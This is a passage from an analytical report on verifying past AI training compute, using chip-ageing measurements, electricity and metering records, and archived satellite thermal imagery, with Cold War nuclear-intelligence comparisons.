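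The best evidence from working computers comes from IBM. *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors* (Lu and Jenkins, 2012) reports more than 500 days of data from z196 mainframes in use by customers. Each processor chip had five monitors, which took a reading once a week. Each reading takes about half a millisecond, so the reference oscillator would run for only 0.26 seconds in ten years and would hardly age. A 10-millivolt change in supply voltage alters an oscillator's frequency by about 1%, as much as years of ageing might. In a calibration test, the two oscillators' readings each varied by about 0.6%, but their ratio varied by only 0.015%, which is precise enough, in principle, to detect the 0.04% change in the example above.

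The monitors worked, and the wear followed the expected power law. Lu and Jenkins fitted an exponent of 0.174 to one machine. That machine ran at a voltage about 80 millivolts higher than a second one and was about 13 degrees hotter, and it aged visibly faster. An inspector who saw only the wear might conclude that the first machine had run for longer.

Lu and Jenkins also did not know how much the chips had aged before the first reading in the field, because the manufacturer had stressed and tested them before installing them. They could measure only the change since that reading, and they found that very different combinations of exponent, earlier stress and ageing rate could fit the same data well.

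This missing starting point can have a large effect. Suppose a chip had the equivalent of 30 days' use before its first reading, and the exponent n is 0.17. Its shift over the next 500 days would be no larger than a fresh chip's shift in its first two days. The exponent matters almost as much. Suppose an analyst knew the shift after one day and extrapolated with the theoretical exponent of about 0.16 when the true one was 0.174. A chip that had run for 1,000 days would then appear to have run for about 1,800.

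### Errors that remain after averaging

Averaging over thousands of chips would remove much of the measurement noise and the random differences between chips. Babu and colleagues explain that the defects behind BTI and hot-carrier damage form at random, so even identical transistors age differently. If each chip's shift had an independent error of 10%, the average over 10,000 chips would have an error of 0.1%, or about 0.6% in time for an exponent of 0.17. The analyst has to average the shifts before converting them into time. With an exponent of 0.2, converting each chip's shift first and then averaging would give a time about 10% too long, because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates.

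Errors that affect every chip in the same way, such as a wrong estimate of temperature, do not average out. *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (Isaka, Shintani and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula to convert hours at one temperature into equivalent hours at another. By that formula, an hour at 70°C ages a chip as much as about 1 hour and 40 minutes at 60°C, so an inspector who was wrong by ten degrees about the average temperature of a hall would misjudge its running time by a similar proportion. Even an accurate average may not be enough, because *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026) concludes that realistic temperature differences within a chip can substantially amplify uneven ageing.

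Voltage errors can be just as serious. If γ were 3, an illustrative value, a 1% error in voltage would change the time estimate by about 19% with n at 0.17. Voltage also varies during a job. Jiang (2026) found that running large language models could make a GPU's supply voltage drop momentarily by more than 100 millivolts. GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100, are the chips that do most AI work. Data centres may log temperatures and voltages, but the owner keeps those logs.

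The analyst also needs the right constants for the manufacturing process. *Modeling and Predicting Transistor Aging under Workload Dependency using Machine Learning* (2022) rules out physics-based models for chip designers partly because the models' parameters are confidential, and an analyst would have even less access to them. The analyst could instead buy chips of the same type and measure how they age under known conditions. To cover several years of use, the tests would have to start years in advance or speed up the ageing with heat. With heat, the analyst would have to rely on an estimate of how accelerated ageing corresponds to ageing in normal use.

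The most serious shared error is probably in the baseline, the oscillators' average speed when new. If ageing has slowed them by 2% but the analyst's baseline is 1% too high, the slowdown appears to be 3%, and with n at 0.17 the estimated running time is eleven times the true figure. Manufacturers test chips before selling them, so their records might supply the baseline. As with Iraq's growth media, a supplier's records would be more trustworthy than the buyer's. These records would help more with a state that imports its chips than with one that makes its own.

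### Telling used chips from new ones

Much of the research on chip wear aims only to detect whether a chip has been used, not to measure for how long. Some dealers salvage chips from old equipment and sell them as new, and buyers want to be able to identify them.

Isaka and colleagues tested field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. They bought 35 from different distributors and aged nine at 135°C for one to six hours, which they estimate equals roughly 3 to 18 days of ordinary use. These nine ran either a small test circuit or a simple processor while hot, then rested for five days so that they could recover from some of the wear.

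The researchers filled each chip with ring oscillators and compared neighbouring columns. Neighbouring parts of a new chip run at nearly the same speed, so an abrupt difference suggests that one part has been used more. The less-used columns provide a baseline within the same object, as the undamaged plastic beneath the surface of a pipe seal does. The method identified eight of the nine aged chips and misjudged none of the new ones. It missed a chip with the equivalent of three days' use, and the researchers claim it can detect six days or more. An earlier method tested on the same chips missed all nine.

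These error rates are somewhat optimistic because they use the cutoff between new and used chips that worked best on the same results. The method also depends on some parts of a chip being used more than others. The test circuits occupied only part of each chip, whereas AI chips consist largely of repeated arithmetic units that may all wear at about the same rate. An inspector also cannot add oscillators to a GPU, because its circuits are fixed.

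In *Silicon Dating*, Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) looked for wear in a type of memory found in nearly all processors. Each memory cell has two halves that push it toward opposite values when the power comes on, and small differences between their transistors determine whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. Software tends to keep the same values in the same cells for long periods, which ages one half more than the other and gradually shifts the starting pattern. New chips of a given model have similar overall patterns, so the researchers did not need a record of each chip's original pattern.

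They aged small microcontrollers, simple processors of the kind found in appliances, with heat and extra voltage while running five typical programs.

| Equivalent age | Correctly classified without knowing the software | Correctly classified when the software was known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| 5 years | 84.1% | 92.0% |

The improvement between five months and five years is modest, because most of the measurable change happened in the first three or four months.

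A yes-or-no test works much better with many chips. *Detection of fraudulently recycled integrated circuits* proposes a small sensor and reports, from simulations, that a random sample of 130 chips is enough to identify a recycled batch at the 1% significance level. Inspectors might use a similar test on AI chips that a state had declared as unused spares. Testing a few hundred chips might show whether a stock of 20,000 had stayed in their boxes since delivery, as declared. The chipmaker would probably have to help inspectors read suitable sensors or the memory's starting pattern, and the test would have to allow for wear from factory testing.

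Ageing can also leave traces of the data a chip held. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) showed that a previous user's data could be recovered from the ageing of the transistors in a rented cloud FPGA, even after the cloud company had wiped the chip. This worked for values that had stayed in the same place for hours. The numbers inside a GPU change constantly during training, so there is little reason to expect a readable record of a past training run.

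### What is known about data-centre GPUs

Nobody appears to have published measurements of transistor ageing in data-centre GPUs. Chipmakers and large operators may have such data, since they need to know how long their hardware will last. Some research on "aging" in GPU systems is about software instead. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026), for example, looks for programs that slow down after running continuously for 36 hours.

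*Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that designers leave a timing margin so that a chip keeps working correctly as its transistors slow down. A GPU that has been in use for three years can therefore run at the same clock speed as a new one, so an inspector could not rely on a simple speed test to tell how long a chip was used.

Failures are much better documented. The Titan supercomputer ran from 2012 to 2019, and its operators recorded when and where its GPUs failed. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of these GPUs. The first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the computer in 1,127 of them, and a memory error too large to correct automatically in 3,093. GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cage. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) reports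 that an earlier study linked failures to how well heat dispersed in the room.

In principle, counting failures could be a better way to estimate running time than measuring transistor wear. Babu and colleagues describe a fairly stable failure rate during most of a chip's life, followed by a sharp rise after seven to ten years. While the rate is stable, twice the running time produces about twice as many failures, so the sensitivity factor is close to 1. With 3,000 failures, chance alone would cause an error of about 2%. But the rate depends on heat, the chip model and defects in particular batches, and an outsider would not know the rate for a rival's data centre. Operators also remove failed GPUs, so inspectors would have to count failures from the owner's maintenance records.

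### Other wear and counters in a server

Servers contain other parts that wear out, as well as electronic counters that record use directly. The table compares the main candidates by how they work, because none appears to have been tested for estimating past compute.

| Trace | What increases it | Type of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory in storage drives | Writing and erasing data | Physical wear, with a counter in the drive | Depends on how often the developer saves data |
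| Power-on hours | Time switched on | Electronic record | Counts idle and busy hours alike |
| Memory-error logs | Faults during operation | Electronic record | Faults also depend on heat and defects |
| Fan bearings | Time and fan speed | Physical wear | Staff replace fans, and liquid cooling reduces the need for them |
| Solder joints | Repeated heating and cooling | Physical wear | One long, steady job causes fewer temperature changes than many short ones |

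Wear in flash memory depends on how much data was written, which is not necessarily a measure of compute. Erasing and rewriting a cell slightly damages its insulation, and worn cells make more errors. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model that let them resume after a failure. A developer who saves one every hour writes twice as much checkpoint data as one who saves every two hours, even if they train identical models.

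Memory-error logs can cover long periods in detail. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors from 1,168 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer, including H100s. A busy GPU has more chances to log an error, but a single defective chip may log the same fault many times.

An electronic hour counter goes up by one for each hour of use, so its sensitivity factor is 1 and it needs no model of temperature or voltage. But the count is stored in memory, and someone with enough control of the device may be able to change it. Physical wear is much harder to reverse but gives only a very rough estimate of time. Inspectors could use wear to check for large falsifications of the counter. If the counter showed one month for a chip that had run for three years, the threshold shift would be about 84% larger than expected, which should be noticeable even with an error of 20%. If the counter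 showed two and a half years, the shift would be only about 3% larger than expected, which is well within that error.

An owner might also try to alter the wear itself. Williams and colleagues tested deliberate attempts to reverse ageing in memory and found that an attacker would need a great deal of time to lower their method's accuracy, and even then by less than eight per cent. Doing this to tens of thousands of AI chips would be a large undertaking, though nobody appears to have tested how well it would work on them.

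### Time under stress and compute

Even a perfect measurement of BTI would show only how long a chip had been under electrical stress, adjusted for heat and voltage, not how many operations it had done. Transistors in an idle but powered chip still age, so of two chips with identical wear, one may have run at 30% utilisation and the other at 50%.

Busy chips tend to run hotter and so age faster. But by Isaka and colleagues' formula, 100 days at 70°C produce about the same wear as 166 days at 60°C, so an inspector could not tell from wear alone whether a chip had been busy, poorly cooled or in use for longer. Hot-carrier damage might be a better guide to activity because it depends more on switching, but the amount of switching per operation varies with the program, the data and the number format. Training and inference use the same arithmetic units, so wear is unlikely to show whether a chip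 helped train a model or only ran one.

Finally, inspectors can examine only the chips that are still there. If the owner has removed a tenth of them, the average wear of the rest stays the same, so inspectors can't tell from it that any are missing.

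## Can electricity records show how much was computed?

Every operation a chip performs uses some electricity, and most data centres buy theirs from a company that meters it for billing. Records of past use may therefore exist outside the data centre, even though nobody was planning an inspection. Electricity use also grows much faster with activity than wear does. Doing the same kind of work for twice as long doubles a site's energy use but increases the threshold shift from BTI in its transistors by only about 13%.

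The CIA faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it tried to estimate Soviet uranium enrichment from the electricity supplied to the plants.

### The power supply to Soviet enrichment plants

Gaseous diffusion takes a lot of electricity. The first Soviet plant needed about 600,000 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. An analyst who knows how much power a plant receives and how efficiently it works can therefore estimate its output.

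Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967) describes how his colleague Charles Reeves did the first half of this for the Urals. In 1958 Reeves, who had once managed the flow of electricity around Boston, found a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals power network. A diagram on the wall showed the region's power stations, substations and transmission lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture.

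Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station because a Soviet trade journal had published the arrangement of its lines. British visitors had counted the generators at two other stations, and their counts matched the symbols on the wall. He worked out the rest over several months from about 100 Soviet articles, reports by delegations and returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from the ground and by camera balloons. A Soviet book gave the length of one line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. When Reeves measured that distance along the railway, it ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant.

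In April 1959 he estimated that the plant received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%, and that the plutonium site at Kyshtym received 150 megawatts, give or take 30%. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk, and analysts concluded from the pictures that his figure for the plant was about 10% too high. The agreement is impressive, but the analysts' figure was also an estimate rather than a meter reading.

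CIA economists instead estimated how much electricity the region generated and subtracted what ordinary users consumed. This method works only if the analyst knows about all the large ordinary users. A report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center (1961) answered a request to search part of the Urals for new industries that might account for a large demand for power.

Estimating uranium production from power use was much harder. Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into the diffusion plants, but was still very unsure how efficient the plants were, and therefore how much they produced. Lowenhaupt recalled in *Mission to Birch Woods* that he had expected aerial photographs to improve production estimates quickly, but they took months to interpret, partly because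 Soviet engineers had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones.

American analysts also missed a change of technology at the site Reeves had studied. Verkh-Neyvinsk, now Novouralsk, opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial one running by 1964. In July 1964, American analysts judged in an intelligence estimate that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely. Soviet officials had encouraged this mistake by keeping quiet when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet project, patented the centrifuge design in the West. They wanted outsiders to think the country still relied on diffusion.

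According to Rosatom's *From Centrifuges to Batteries and 3D Printers*, centrifuges saved a "huge amount of electric energy". Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity as diffusion for the same separative work. Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011) estimates that centrifuges did about 70% of all Soviet separative work up to 1988. If those centrifuges had all been as efficient as modern ones, an analyst who knew the total electricity exactly but assumed it all went to diffusion would have found less than a third of the work. The early machines were probably less efficient, so the error would have been somewhat smaller.

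The accuracy of American estimates of Soviet production from the time is hard to judge. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises one that put Soviet output at 76 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, or its equivalent, by mid-1961. The summary doesn't explain how much the estimate relied on electricity data, and Russia doesn't appear to have published a figure to compare it with.

### Who keeps a data centre's electricity records

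An inspector today would have much better evidence than a censored photograph. The table describes common practice for large electricity customers. Retention periods in particular differ between countries and companies, so those entries are rough.

| Record | Who holds it | Usual resolution | Usual retention | Can the data centre's owner alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval meter readings | Utility or metering company | 5 to 60 minutes | Several years | Not without the holder's help |
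| Measurements on power lines and at substations | Grid operator | A few seconds, though archives may keep only averages | Months to years | Not without the operator's help |
| Bills | Utility and owner | Monthly totals, often with the highest demand | 5 to 10 years, for tax and accounting | Only the owner's copy |
| Building, grid-connection and environmental permits | Public authorities and grid operator | Capacity only, not actual use | Often decades | The owner supplies the figures but can't easily change them later |
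| Fuel for on-site generators | Fuel supplier, owner and sometimes a regulator | Each delivery of diesel; hourly or daily for piped gas | Several years | Only the owner's logs |
| Power-quality sensors, which monitor how steady the voltage is | Utility, grid operator or owner | Thousands of samples a second, usually saved as ten-minute summaries and short recordings of disturbances | Weeks to years | Depends on who installed them |

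Interval readings and bills are probably the best of these. The buyer would complain if the readings were too high and the seller would lose money if they were too low, so each checked the other at the time. A permit is less informative but may survive longest. If a permit shows that a site's grid connection could carry only 50 megawatts, the site cannot have drawn the reference run's 140 megawatts from the grid.

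The last column of the table treats the owner as the party under inspection, but under a treaty that party is a state. China's main grid companies are state-owned, and any government could pressure a private utility. UNSCOM exposed Iraq's purchases of growth media because foreign sellers had kept their own records. But most countries generate nearly all their own electricity, so usually no foreign seller has a copy of the records.

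Inspectors could still test whether a utility's records are consistent, because the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out plus some losses. To conceal a data centre's consumption, a forger would also have to change the figures for the lines that supplied it, the power stations, and perhaps other customers. This check works well locally, where 140 megawatts may be most of a substation's load, but it is useless for a whole country. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and the reference run's 490 GWh is about 0.005% of that, far less than the ordinary errors in national statistics.

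Some AI data centres also burn gas in their own turbines, and the grid's records do not include this electricity. Inspectors would therefore have to ask fuel suppliers for information as well as checking electricity bills. Generating all of the reference run's electricity on site at 40% efficiency would take about 115 million cubic metres of natural gas. With diesel, it would take about 120 million litres, or 28 large tanker lorries a day for 146 days.

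### From energy to operations

The reference run uses 490 GWh for 5×10^26 FLOP, or about 3.5 picojoules for each useful operation (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules). The energy per operation varies widely, and the owner controls most of the things that change it, so an inspector can't reliably calculate the number of operations by dividing the energy on the bill by 3.5 picojoules.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine how much this matters. They describe a chip's power at any moment as

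P = r × F + P0

Here F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P0 is the overhead power, which the chip would draw even if it did no arithmetic, for instance because current leaks through its transistors. Adding up the chip's power over time gives the total energy.

Most of the energy in r goes into charging and discharging small electrical capacitances as circuits switch between 0 and 1:

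r = α × (C / N) × V²

C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in one tick of the chip's clock, N is the number of operations completed per tick, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed is not in the formula because, at a fixed voltage, a faster clock increases power and operations per second in the same proportion, so the energy per operation stays the same. But a faster clock usually requires a higher voltage, which raises r.

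An outside meter measures only the power drawn, P. The same reading could come from a chip doing few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. Reeves's successors had the same problem with the diffusion plants, since a megawatt could have enriched more or less uranium depending on equipment they couldn't see.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the size of this effect on an A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. They had it multiply 2,048-by-2,048 grids of numbers so they could calculate exactly how many operations it had done. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two ways of storing the data.

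| What changes | Most expensive case relative to cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.88 times |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 times (assumed from device physics, not measured) |

Data values affect energy use because a circuit uses little energy unless its bits change. Multiplying zeros took the least energy, and data that flipped every input bit at each step took among the most. Random numbers, which are closer to real model data, took about as much. The storage location made little difference because this kind of multiplication reuses each number many times. Kimpson and colleagues expect it to matter much more for jobs that spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

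Across all 60 combinations, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, so one kilowatt-hour could power between 1.8×10^17 and 4.6×10^18 operations on a chip. An inspector would face a narrower range in practice, because nobody would train a large model at the least efficient rates. With the number format fixed at 16 bits, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An inspector who knew only a site's energy use and number format could therefore be wrong about the compute by a factor of two, before accounting for cooling or other equipment.

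The overhead varies too. The idle A100 drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts immediately after heavy work. A meter cannot distinguish these states from a small amount of computing.

A chip can also execute more operations than a model needs. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. The electricity used covers both calculations, but the compute figure for the model usually includes only one.

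### What a trusted meter leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues consider how much undeclared work a chip could do, on top of the work its owner declared, without using enough extra energy to raise suspicion. They assume that the inspector has a reliable meter on the chip's power supply and knows that the declared work took place. They express the answer as a fraction of the chip's capacity, meaning the number of operations it could have done over the period at its peak rate in the declared number format.

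The energy reading limits this fraction to at most

[h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP0 / F_max] / r_extra

In this formula, h is the share of capacity that the declared work used, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each declared operation might have needed. ΔP0 is the uncertainty in the overhead, F_max is the peak rate, and r_extra is the least energy that an undeclared operation could need. The limit is high if the inspector is unsure how much energy the declared work should have used, or if undeclared operations could need little energy.

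Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work used a share h of the chip's capacity, at most 1 − h of the period was free. The A100's peak rate is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so in the free time it could do up to 2 × (1 − h) times as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

For declared 16-bit work, the measured values make the energy limit 2.14h + 0.26. This limit rises with h while the time limit falls, and the two are equal at h = 0.42. The amount of undeclared work that the inspector cannot exclude is largest there, at 1.16 machine-capacities. It can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations and the undeclared work could use the faster format. The reference run's utilisation, 40%, is close to this worst case. In real training, however, the chip spends much of the remaining time waiting for data,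 so less of that time is available for other work than the formula assumes. With the peak rates that the researchers achieved on their A100, the maximum falls to 0.91.

The figure of 1.16 also depends on every uncertain quantity taking its worst value at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. The researchers' adversarial test showed that at least 0.41 machine-capacities of undeclared work could go unnoticed. But they could not control the A100's clock, so their measurements cover only a narrow range of voltages. An owner who could vary the voltage freely might widen the uncertainty.

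An inspector with more information can lower the limit considerably. Each row of the table also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. The last column applies the fractions to the reference run's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could do at most 1.25×10^27 FLOP in 146 days at their peak 16-bit rate.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Undeclared work not excluded, in machine-capacities | Scaled to the reference run's cluster |
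|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter, and the declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 | about 1.4×10^27 FLOP |
| The inspector re-runs the declared work, knowing the original clock speed and where the chip kept its data | 0.34 | about 4×10^26 FLOP |
| Undeclared operations need at least as much energy as in a typical language model | 0.071 | about 9×10^25 FLOP |
| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 | about 7×10^25 FLOP |

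With only the meter and the number format, the inspector could not rule out an undeclared computation almost three times the size of the reference run. With every condition in place, that limit falls to about a seventh of the run. These scaled figures are only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s and give no limit for several chips working together. In a cluster, the owner also chooses how to divide the declared work between chips, and the researchers call the effect of this choice an open question.

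Re-running the declared work helps because the inspector can measure how much energy it should have used. But the chip's voltage depends on its clock speed, and inspectors have no reliable way to observe the clock speed today. Without that information, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1, hardly better than before. Their figure of 0.34 also allows for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the inspector's hardware and the owner's, slightly more than the difference they found between several A100s of the same model. For hardware from a different manufacturer, they suggest allowing for 0.2 picojoules, which would raise the figure to 0.54.

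The biggest improvement, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about what the undeclared work was. The additional operations that used the least energy in the tests used 0.51 picojoules each, but they only multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing. Kimpson and colleagues then measured two versions of a transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model, taken from a small open model and run on real text. These needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much. That seems a reasonable guide to useful work, but they say it is not a lower limit for every useful computation, and other models or newer chips might need less.

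An alternative is to assume that anyone secretly training a frontier model would use 16-bit arithmetic. This reduces the starting figure from 1.16 to 0.66. The assumption was sensible for the A100, whose only 8-bit format is for integers. It would be less safe for the H100, which also has an 8-bit floating-point format that some developers already use for training.

### Why old records are weaker, and what they can still do

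All these figures are reliable only if nobody has tampered with the meter or its records. Historical readings have sat for years in databases that employees of the utility or the state could edit. The readings also usually cover a whole site, including cooling, networking and sometimes other customers' machines. If the inspector misjudges the share of electricity that went to these other uses by 10 percentage points, the error for the reference run is 49 of its 490 GWh, enough for 5×10^25 FLOP at the run's average efficiency.

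Confirming the declared work is also harder after the event. Baker and colleagues propose combining power meters with trusted chips that re-run parts of a declared workload. For a run from three years ago, this would work only if the developer had kept the data, code and checkpoints and the inspector could find chips of the same type. Even then, the inspector could learn the clock speeds and the temperature of idle chips only from the owner's logs, if they were recorded. An inspector with old records is therefore unlikely to do better than the first row of the table and will probably do worse.

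Electricity records can still give a useful upper limit on compute. Suppose a site with H100s has records of using 49 GWh in a year, a tenth of the reference run's consumption. At 1.4 kW per chip, the site could have done at most 1.25×10^26 FLOP, even with its chips running constantly at their peak 16-bit rate. If a lower voltage and 8-bit arithmetic together tripled the work done per joule, the limit would still be below 4×10^26 FLOP. The site could not have done the reference run alone, whatever utilisation its owner claimed. This holds only if the records include every source of power.

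The limit also depends on knowing which chips were installed, just as the Soviet estimates depended on knowing whether a plant used diffusion or centrifuges. By the manufacturer's ratings, an A100 uses 400 watts to do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1.3 picojoules per operation. An H100 uses 700 watts to do 989 trillion, or about 0.7 picojoules per operation. An owner who replaced A100s with H100s could therefore almost double a site's compute without using more electricity.

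A year of monthly electricity bills gives nearly as good an upper limit on total compute as readings taken every second. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, this limit depends only on total energy, because the energy per operation can change from moment to moment. They expect real chips to be less flexible, so a detailed record could probably lower the limit somewhat.

Detailed records are more useful for showing when a site was busy and perhaps what it was doing. The reference run would probably appear as nearly five months of high, steady demand, whereas a site answering users' requests would often use less power at night. During training, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, which can make a site's power rise and fall every few seconds. A power-quality sensor might record these swings, but ten-minute summaries would average them out.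 Many operators also smooth them to avoid disturbing the grid.

Electricity records could also expose a false claim that a site was idle. The idle A100 drew between 16% and 24% of its rated power. If the reference run's whole site behaved the same way, it would use 22 to 34 megawatts when idle. Readings of 120 megawatts over several months would therefore disprove the claim, even if the energy per operation were unknown, but they would not show that the chips had been training a model. The method would also miss jobs small enough to fall within the 12-megawatt range in idle power. Over 146 days, that range adds up to about 42 GWh, enough for 4×10^25 FLOP at the reference run's efficiency.

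Finally, a grid operator's records might help inspectors find sites that a state had not declared. Reeves identified the Soviet nuclear sites on the wall diagram partly because they had large substations that no nearby city needed. Inspectors could list every grid connection above, say, 50 megawatts and ask what each one supplied. Most would supply smelters, steelworks, chemical plants and declared data centres. But if a developer divided the reference run between twenty sites of 5,000 chips, each site would draw only about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories.

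## Can archived satellite images show how heavily a data centre was used?

Some satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days, and their operators keep the images. An inspector can therefore look back at a site that nobody was watching at the time. A government can't alter a foreign satellite's old images, though it can pressure a utility to change its old meter readings.

Archived satellite images are good evidence that a data centre existed and fairly good evidence of how much power its equipment could handle. They are much weaker evidence of how much power the data centre actually used, which matters most for estimating past compute use. Nuclear analysts have had the same difficulty with reactors and enrichment plants.

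### Steam and heat from nuclear plants

Reactors and diffusion plants give off a lot of waste heat. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, examined how well satellites could detect it. The simplest sign is the plume of water droplets that forms as warm, damp air leaves a cooling tower. An American spy satellite photographed such plumes at two Soviet reactors in Seversk in 1971, and analysts still rely on them. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, reported that steam had appeared periodically beside a new Chinese reprocessing plant since January and concluded that the plant had probably started up.

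A plume is good evidence that a plant is running, but an analyst can infer little from it about the plant's power. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that the plume from one of the Seversk towers could be anywhere from 20 to 500 metres long with no change in the reactor, depending on the air's humidity and turbulence. Israel's Dimona reactor might produce hardly any plume because the air around it is dry. An operator could also eliminate a plume by mixing outside air into the tower, though the tower would then cool less well.

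Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation, which warm surfaces emit more strongly than cool ones. In August 1987, an image of a lake beside the Soviet nuclear complex at Ozersk showed a stream of discharged water up to 10°C warmer than the rest of the lake. All five plutonium reactors there had reportedly closed by the end of 1990, but an image from May 1993 showed a larger warm area, up to 15°C warmer than the rest of the lake. Zhang and von Hippel presumed that the heat came from reactors making tritium. The 1993 image showed that reactors were running but not what they were making. Heat from a data centre would likewise not show what its chips were doing.

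The best thermal results for enrichment came from Portsmouth, an American diffusion plant that typically drew about 1,000 megawatts. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, found that analysts could very likely recognise that such a plant was operating, in clear weather and for most of the year. He was less sure that they could tell when one of Portsmouth's three process buildings had shut down. He concluded that thermal images were too easy to defeat to serve as proof on their own, but might give inspectors a reason to visit.

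Smaller plants were harder to assess. The main building of China's Lanzhou diffusion plant was only 60 metres wide, half the width of a pixel in the satellite's thermal camera, and did not show up in a 1989 image. Zhang and von Hippel couldn't tell whether the plant was off or the camera had failed to detect its heat. A 1992 image of two European centrifuge plants also showed no convincing sign of heat.

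### A test at Yongbyon

*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, by Beyond Parallel, a Korea project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, tests the method more systematically. It compares thermal images from January 2022 to March 2024 with other sources' reports on the two reactors at Yongbyon. The images showed strong heat in eight months. In seven other months they showed only weak heat, although at least one reactor was known to be running, and in February 2023 they showed none from a reactor that had been discharging cooling water three days earlier. The images therefore showed strong heat in at most about half of the months when a reactor was running.

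Beyond Parallel found no strong heat while the reactors were off, and suggests that a strong signal therefore means they are probably running. This seems plausible, but the report discusses only three interruptions. Even if a third of images from idle periods falsely showed strong heat, there would be a 30% chance of seeing none in three.

Other warm objects can also mislead an analyst. In Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*, the evidence from early 2022 was a semicircle of open water around the reactor's discharge pipe. The rest of the river was frozen, so the open water is hard to explain without warm water. The later study attributed another warm patch in the river that January to rocks and sand that low water had exposed to the sun. Heat from Yongbyon's other buildings suggested that people were using them, but not necessarily that the equipment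 was running.

Even a perfect record of when the reactor ran would not show at what power it ran, and uncertainty about power was the main source of error in de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's production estimate.

### Krypton in the air

One remote method, measuring krypton-85 in the air, did produce an estimate of total past production. Reprocessing used reactor fuel releases this radioactive gas, which has a half-life of 10.8 years. It builds up in the atmosphere because it is difficult to capture, doesn't react with other substances and doesn't wash out in rain. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, recounts how British planes secretly collected air over the Soviet Union in the 1950s to look for it.

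In the 1980s, independent American scientists used published measurements of krypton-85 in the Northern Hemisphere to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had ever separated. They corrected for radioactive decay and subtracted the known contribution from American production. The remainder was almost entirely Soviet, because other countries had released little by comparison. Krypton-85 from all the Soviet plants had accumulated in the atmosphere, so the estimate included any secret ones.

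Krypton-85 is much less useful for studying a single plant, because the amount that reaches a detector depends on the wind. *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* (2008) used air measurements from Tsukuba in Japan to estimate how reliably they would reveal reprocessing at the nearby Tokai plant.

| Plutonium separated per day | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
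| 100 g | 10% |
| 300 g | 50% |
| 900 g | 80% |

Decades of civilian reprocessing have since raised the background level of krypton-85. Schoeppner and Glaser (*Present and future potential of krypton-85*, 2016) conclude that only plants separating at least a bomb's worth of plutonium a week now have a chance of being detected. Schoeppner estimates that inspectors would need about 50 air samples a day from random places to search an area the size of China with 90% certainty, or 150 for a plant making only one or two bombs' worth a year.

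Data centres release nothing comparable. Their waste heat and water vapour soon disperse and look the same as those from other sources, so the only remote record of these emissions is what instruments captured at the time.

### The thermal archive

The table lists the main civilian thermal instruments whose images an analyst might use. The figures for the first three come from Zhang and von Hippel, and those for Landsat 8 and 9 from Beyond Parallel.

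| Instrument | Width of a thermal pixel | Time between passes | Launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 120 m | 16 days | 1984 |
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 16 days | 1999 |
| ASTER | 90 m | 16 days | 1999 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 together | about 100 m | about 8 days | 2013 and 2021 |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | about 70 m | a few days, at varying times of day | 2018 |
| HOTSAT-1, a commercial satellite | about 3.5 m | irregular | 2023 |

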